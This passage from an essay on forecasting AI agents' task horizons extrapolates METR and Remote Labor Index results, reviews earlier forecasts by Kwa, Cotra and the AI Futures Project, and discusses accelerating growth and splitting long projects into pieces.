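The earlier date is more likely to be right, because a shared slope predicted results better in METR's own tests. At 50% success, whether the slope is shared matters much less, since the two versions give July 2028 and May 2029. The argument for very slow progress therefore applies mainly to work that agents must do reliably.

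Growth could also slow on METR's own tasks. If the recent speed came from labs devoting a rising share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, growth should slow once that share can't rise much further. Suppose the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months until the end of 2027 and then returns to doubling every seven months. With a penalty of 14, agents would reach 50% success on month-long projects in August 2029, about nine months later than if the faster rate had continued.

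### Extrapolating the freelance scores

Scores on the Remote Labor Index provide a check that doesn't depend on choosing a penalty. The automation rate can't keep rising linearly because it can't exceed 100%, but the logarithm of its odds (the log-odds) can. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals and the success curve keeps its slope, the log-odds for a fixed set of projects rise by the same amount every month.

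The top score was 2.5% in October 2025 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. In log-odds these are

$$\ln\frac{0.025}{0.975} = -3.66, \qquad \ln\frac{0.158}{0.842} = -1.67$$

The log-odds therefore rose by 1.99 in eight months, or about 0.25 a month. At that pace, the automation rate would reach 50% (log-odds of zero) in January 2027 and 80% (log-odds of 1.39) in the summer of 2027.

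A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the line is right. The first score is also based on only six successful projects. Even if the rest of the method were correct, chance alone could put the 50% date anywhere from November 2026 to June 2027. Some of the rise also came from larger budgets, more software and an AI critic, which labs can't keep adding at the same pace.

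A later score is a better test of the line, which predicts an automation rate of 39% for November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% that month, but the close match depends entirely on that one model. The next best, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%. A line drawn to that score instead reaches 50% in mid-2027 and 80% in early 2028.

The score may also level off below 100%. If evaluators of freelance work are as inconsistent as the open-source maintainers in METR's study, or if some projects need a skill that agents lack completely, the log-odds will eventually stop rising.

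For freelance projects, this extrapolation is still probably a better guide than the table of penalties, since the Center for AI Safety found that success on the index doesn't fall as projects get longer. But the index has few projects of more than 100 hours and none that require talking to the client. An 80% score in 2027 or 2028 would mean that agents can do most well-described freelance jobs of the kinds the index covers, though we still wouldn't know when they can take on a month of work inside a company.

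### How earlier forecasts have fared

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and found that agents would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They stressed that even if every measured horizon were ten times too long, in under a decade agents would be able to complete a large fraction of software tasks that take people days or weeks. A tenfold error would delay the projected dates by 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at the seven-month rate.

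So far their range looks too late for tasks like METR's. At the current rate, agents would reach a one-month horizon in September 2027. Even if growth slowed to the old rate tomorrow, they would reach it in June 2028, at the early end of the range. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa wrote in METR's note on the limits of the horizon that a straight-line extrapolation implies a date of 2030.

A single measurement led Ajeya Cotra to more than quadruple a forecast of AI agents' task horizon. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours, Cotra guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and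 Cotra found it hard to believe that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

The horizon would have to double almost twice in six weeks to get from METR's November figure to 100 hours by the end of December, so the revision looks like an overreaction to one very uncertain measurement.

The comparison is a little unfair because Cotra was predicting performance on tasks like those in METR's old suite, while the 27 hours comes from a newer, harder set. She also doubted that METR could build software tasks long enough to measure such a horizon. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter, describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. Agents might have a 100-hour horizon on the older kind of task without anyone being able to show it.

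A more cautious forecast has held up so far. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt thought it unlikely that agents would complete one-month tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. On the current trend, agents would not reach that level until May 2028, even on tidy tasks, so the forecast would fail only if the horizon started doubling about every 2.7 months.

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts more advanced milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using for software. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, which the company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

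These milestones require much more than the ability to complete a month-long project, so if the group's dates are right, realistic projects should become feasible earlier. But those dates have moved a lot:

- In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier models had. One of the main reasons was that it expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.
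- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised this to about 75%.
- The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount.
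- In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The November update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If that happened, agents would reliably do month-long projects a year or more before the July 2029 date in the table above. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to get their dates for a superhuman AI researcher.

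| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up that comes with each point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
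| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match the current speed-up | median February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced the forecasters most, and they calculate from it that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Either progress surprised them or the estimate is too high, and Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell which. The forecasters also say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, although they think these are very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

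### Growth that speeds up

Much of the disagreement about dates comes from whether each doubling will take as long as the one before. In METR's January note, Kwa points out that one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model controls how difficult successive doublings are. Changing only that parameter can move the model's predicted date for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

A simplified calculation shows why. If the first doubling takes $D$ months and each later one takes $r$ times as long as the one before, then $n$ doublings take

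$$D \times \frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

months. The next table again uses a penalty of 14, with a first doubling of 3.6 months.

| Each doubling compared with the last | One-month project (6.4 doublings) | One-year project (10 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | May 2028 | November 2028 |
| the same | October 2028 | November 2029 |
| 10% longer | June 2029 | September 2031 |

For a month-long project, the dates in the first and last rows are 13 months apart. For a year-long project they are almost three years apart, and the difference keeps growing with the length of the project. If every doubling is 10% shorter than the last, all future doublings together take no more than 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. Errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans hardly affect the average doubling time. It is less certain whether doublings are getting shorter,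 because METR estimated rather than measured the human times for most of its longest tasks. A systematic error in those estimates could make recent growth appear to speed up more or less than it did.

METR's note calls one argument for faster-than-exponential growth a good one. An artificial general intelligence that could do whatever people can do would have an infinite horizon, because no task would be too long for it. Exponential growth gives only a finite horizon at any date, so if such an AI is ever built, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. But the argument doesn't show when that would start, and it could be long after agents have mastered month-long projects.

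AI's own contribution to research is a more immediate reason to expect faster growth. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it has roughly doubled the company's rate of progress. Progress comes from both more computing power and better methods, so if AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.

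Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter about equally, so the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each. Without more computing power, discovering methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much research labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to roughly ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up.

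If better AI keeps making researchers faster, the effect could compound. Cotra says a naive extrapolation then implies superintelligence within a year. But the same reasoning also accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which means AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed. Progress accelerates further only if that help grows faster than the difficulty, and neither the self-reports nor METR's public findings show whether it does.

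The effect isn't yet clear in the horizon of public models, which was still growing at about its recent rate in November. If the doubling time fell by half, to 1.8 months, agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long projects like OpenAI's in November 2027 instead of October 2028.

The AI Futures Project now trusts the horizon less as a basis for predicting dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. This avoids choosing a target horizon, but it relies on estimates of the speed-up, which is hard to measure. According to METR's progress report, its controlled trials of developers have become unreliable, partly because some developers refuse to take part or leave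 out the tasks on which they expect AI to help most.

### Splitting a long project into short ones

Agents may not need a horizon as long as the whole project to complete it. Cotra suggests that long projects are easier to divide than short ones, so work may stop getting harder as it gets longer.

An hour spent debugging one failing test is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A simple browser game takes about a day to write and has separate parts, but they keep affecting each other. For example, the rules may depend on how the graphics work. A month-long project is much easier to divide. One person can build the checkout page of an online shop while another builds the inventory system, and having to write down how the parts fit together may even help them. People nearly always divide projects that take years of work.

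Cotra therefore wonders whether most software projects that take many months consist of just a few multi-week tasks. In the extreme version, agents that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. Some agents would manage the project and spend their working week dividing it up, while others would complete the pieces and keep detailed records for the agents that take over next.

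This would hardly change the date for a month-long project, since 80 hours is only about one doubling short of 167. For a project that takes a person a year, it would save 4.6 doublings, or almost 17 months at the current rate. If "consistently" means 80% success, agents would reach 80 hours in January 2028 on METR's tasks and in March 2029 on work like OpenAI's.

Agents have already built some very large programs. Cotra mentions a web browser, a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run) and a new version of an existing game. Each would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than most people expected and than the agents' measured horizons suggested. Cotra thinks agents already have a horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks like these.

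These examples are good evidence that a task's length alone doesn't stop agents, but weaker evidence about client work, because someone had already settled most of the difficult questions. A compiler has to follow a published standard, and programmers can test it on millions of existing programs. When agents copy a game, the original shows them what the result should do. Few clients can describe what they want that precisely.

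Dividing a project also makes checking more important. Suppose a 2,000-hour project consists of 25 pieces of 80 hours each, and agents get each piece right 80% of the time. If nobody notices the failures, the whole project will be right only 0.4% of the time. If a reviewer catches 95% of the failures and agents redo those pieces until they pass, the whole project will be right about 73% of the time. If the reviewer catches only 80% of the failures, the figure falls to 30%. These figures are generous, because they assume that agents can eventually fix every failure the reviewer catches, but agents that fail a task once often fail it again.

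Cotra doubts that the extreme version will fully work. People on a long project benefit from an intuitive understanding of the whole that their written plans don't capture. It might take two months just to divide a six-month project precisely enough for people without this understanding to complete it.

If planning always takes a third as long as the project, no horizon is long enough for every project. Agents would need a two-month horizon to plan a six-month project and a four-month horizon to plan a one-year project. Splitting projects would make each one feasible $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, doublings earlier, which is less than six months at the current rate.

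Agents have an advantage over human teams because they are cheap and can sustain the tedious work of writing far more documentation and tracking far more details. Cotra expects splitting up the work to succeed surprisingly well for a surprisingly large class of software projects. A METR colleague of hers has proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need. A 2,000-hour project that a team could finish in six 40-hour weeks would then count as 240 hours.

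Agents would still have to do the planning, which is hard to train them for. As Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning is harder to apply when it takes a long time to confirm success, and mistakes in a plan for a six-month project may not show until its parts fail to fit together.
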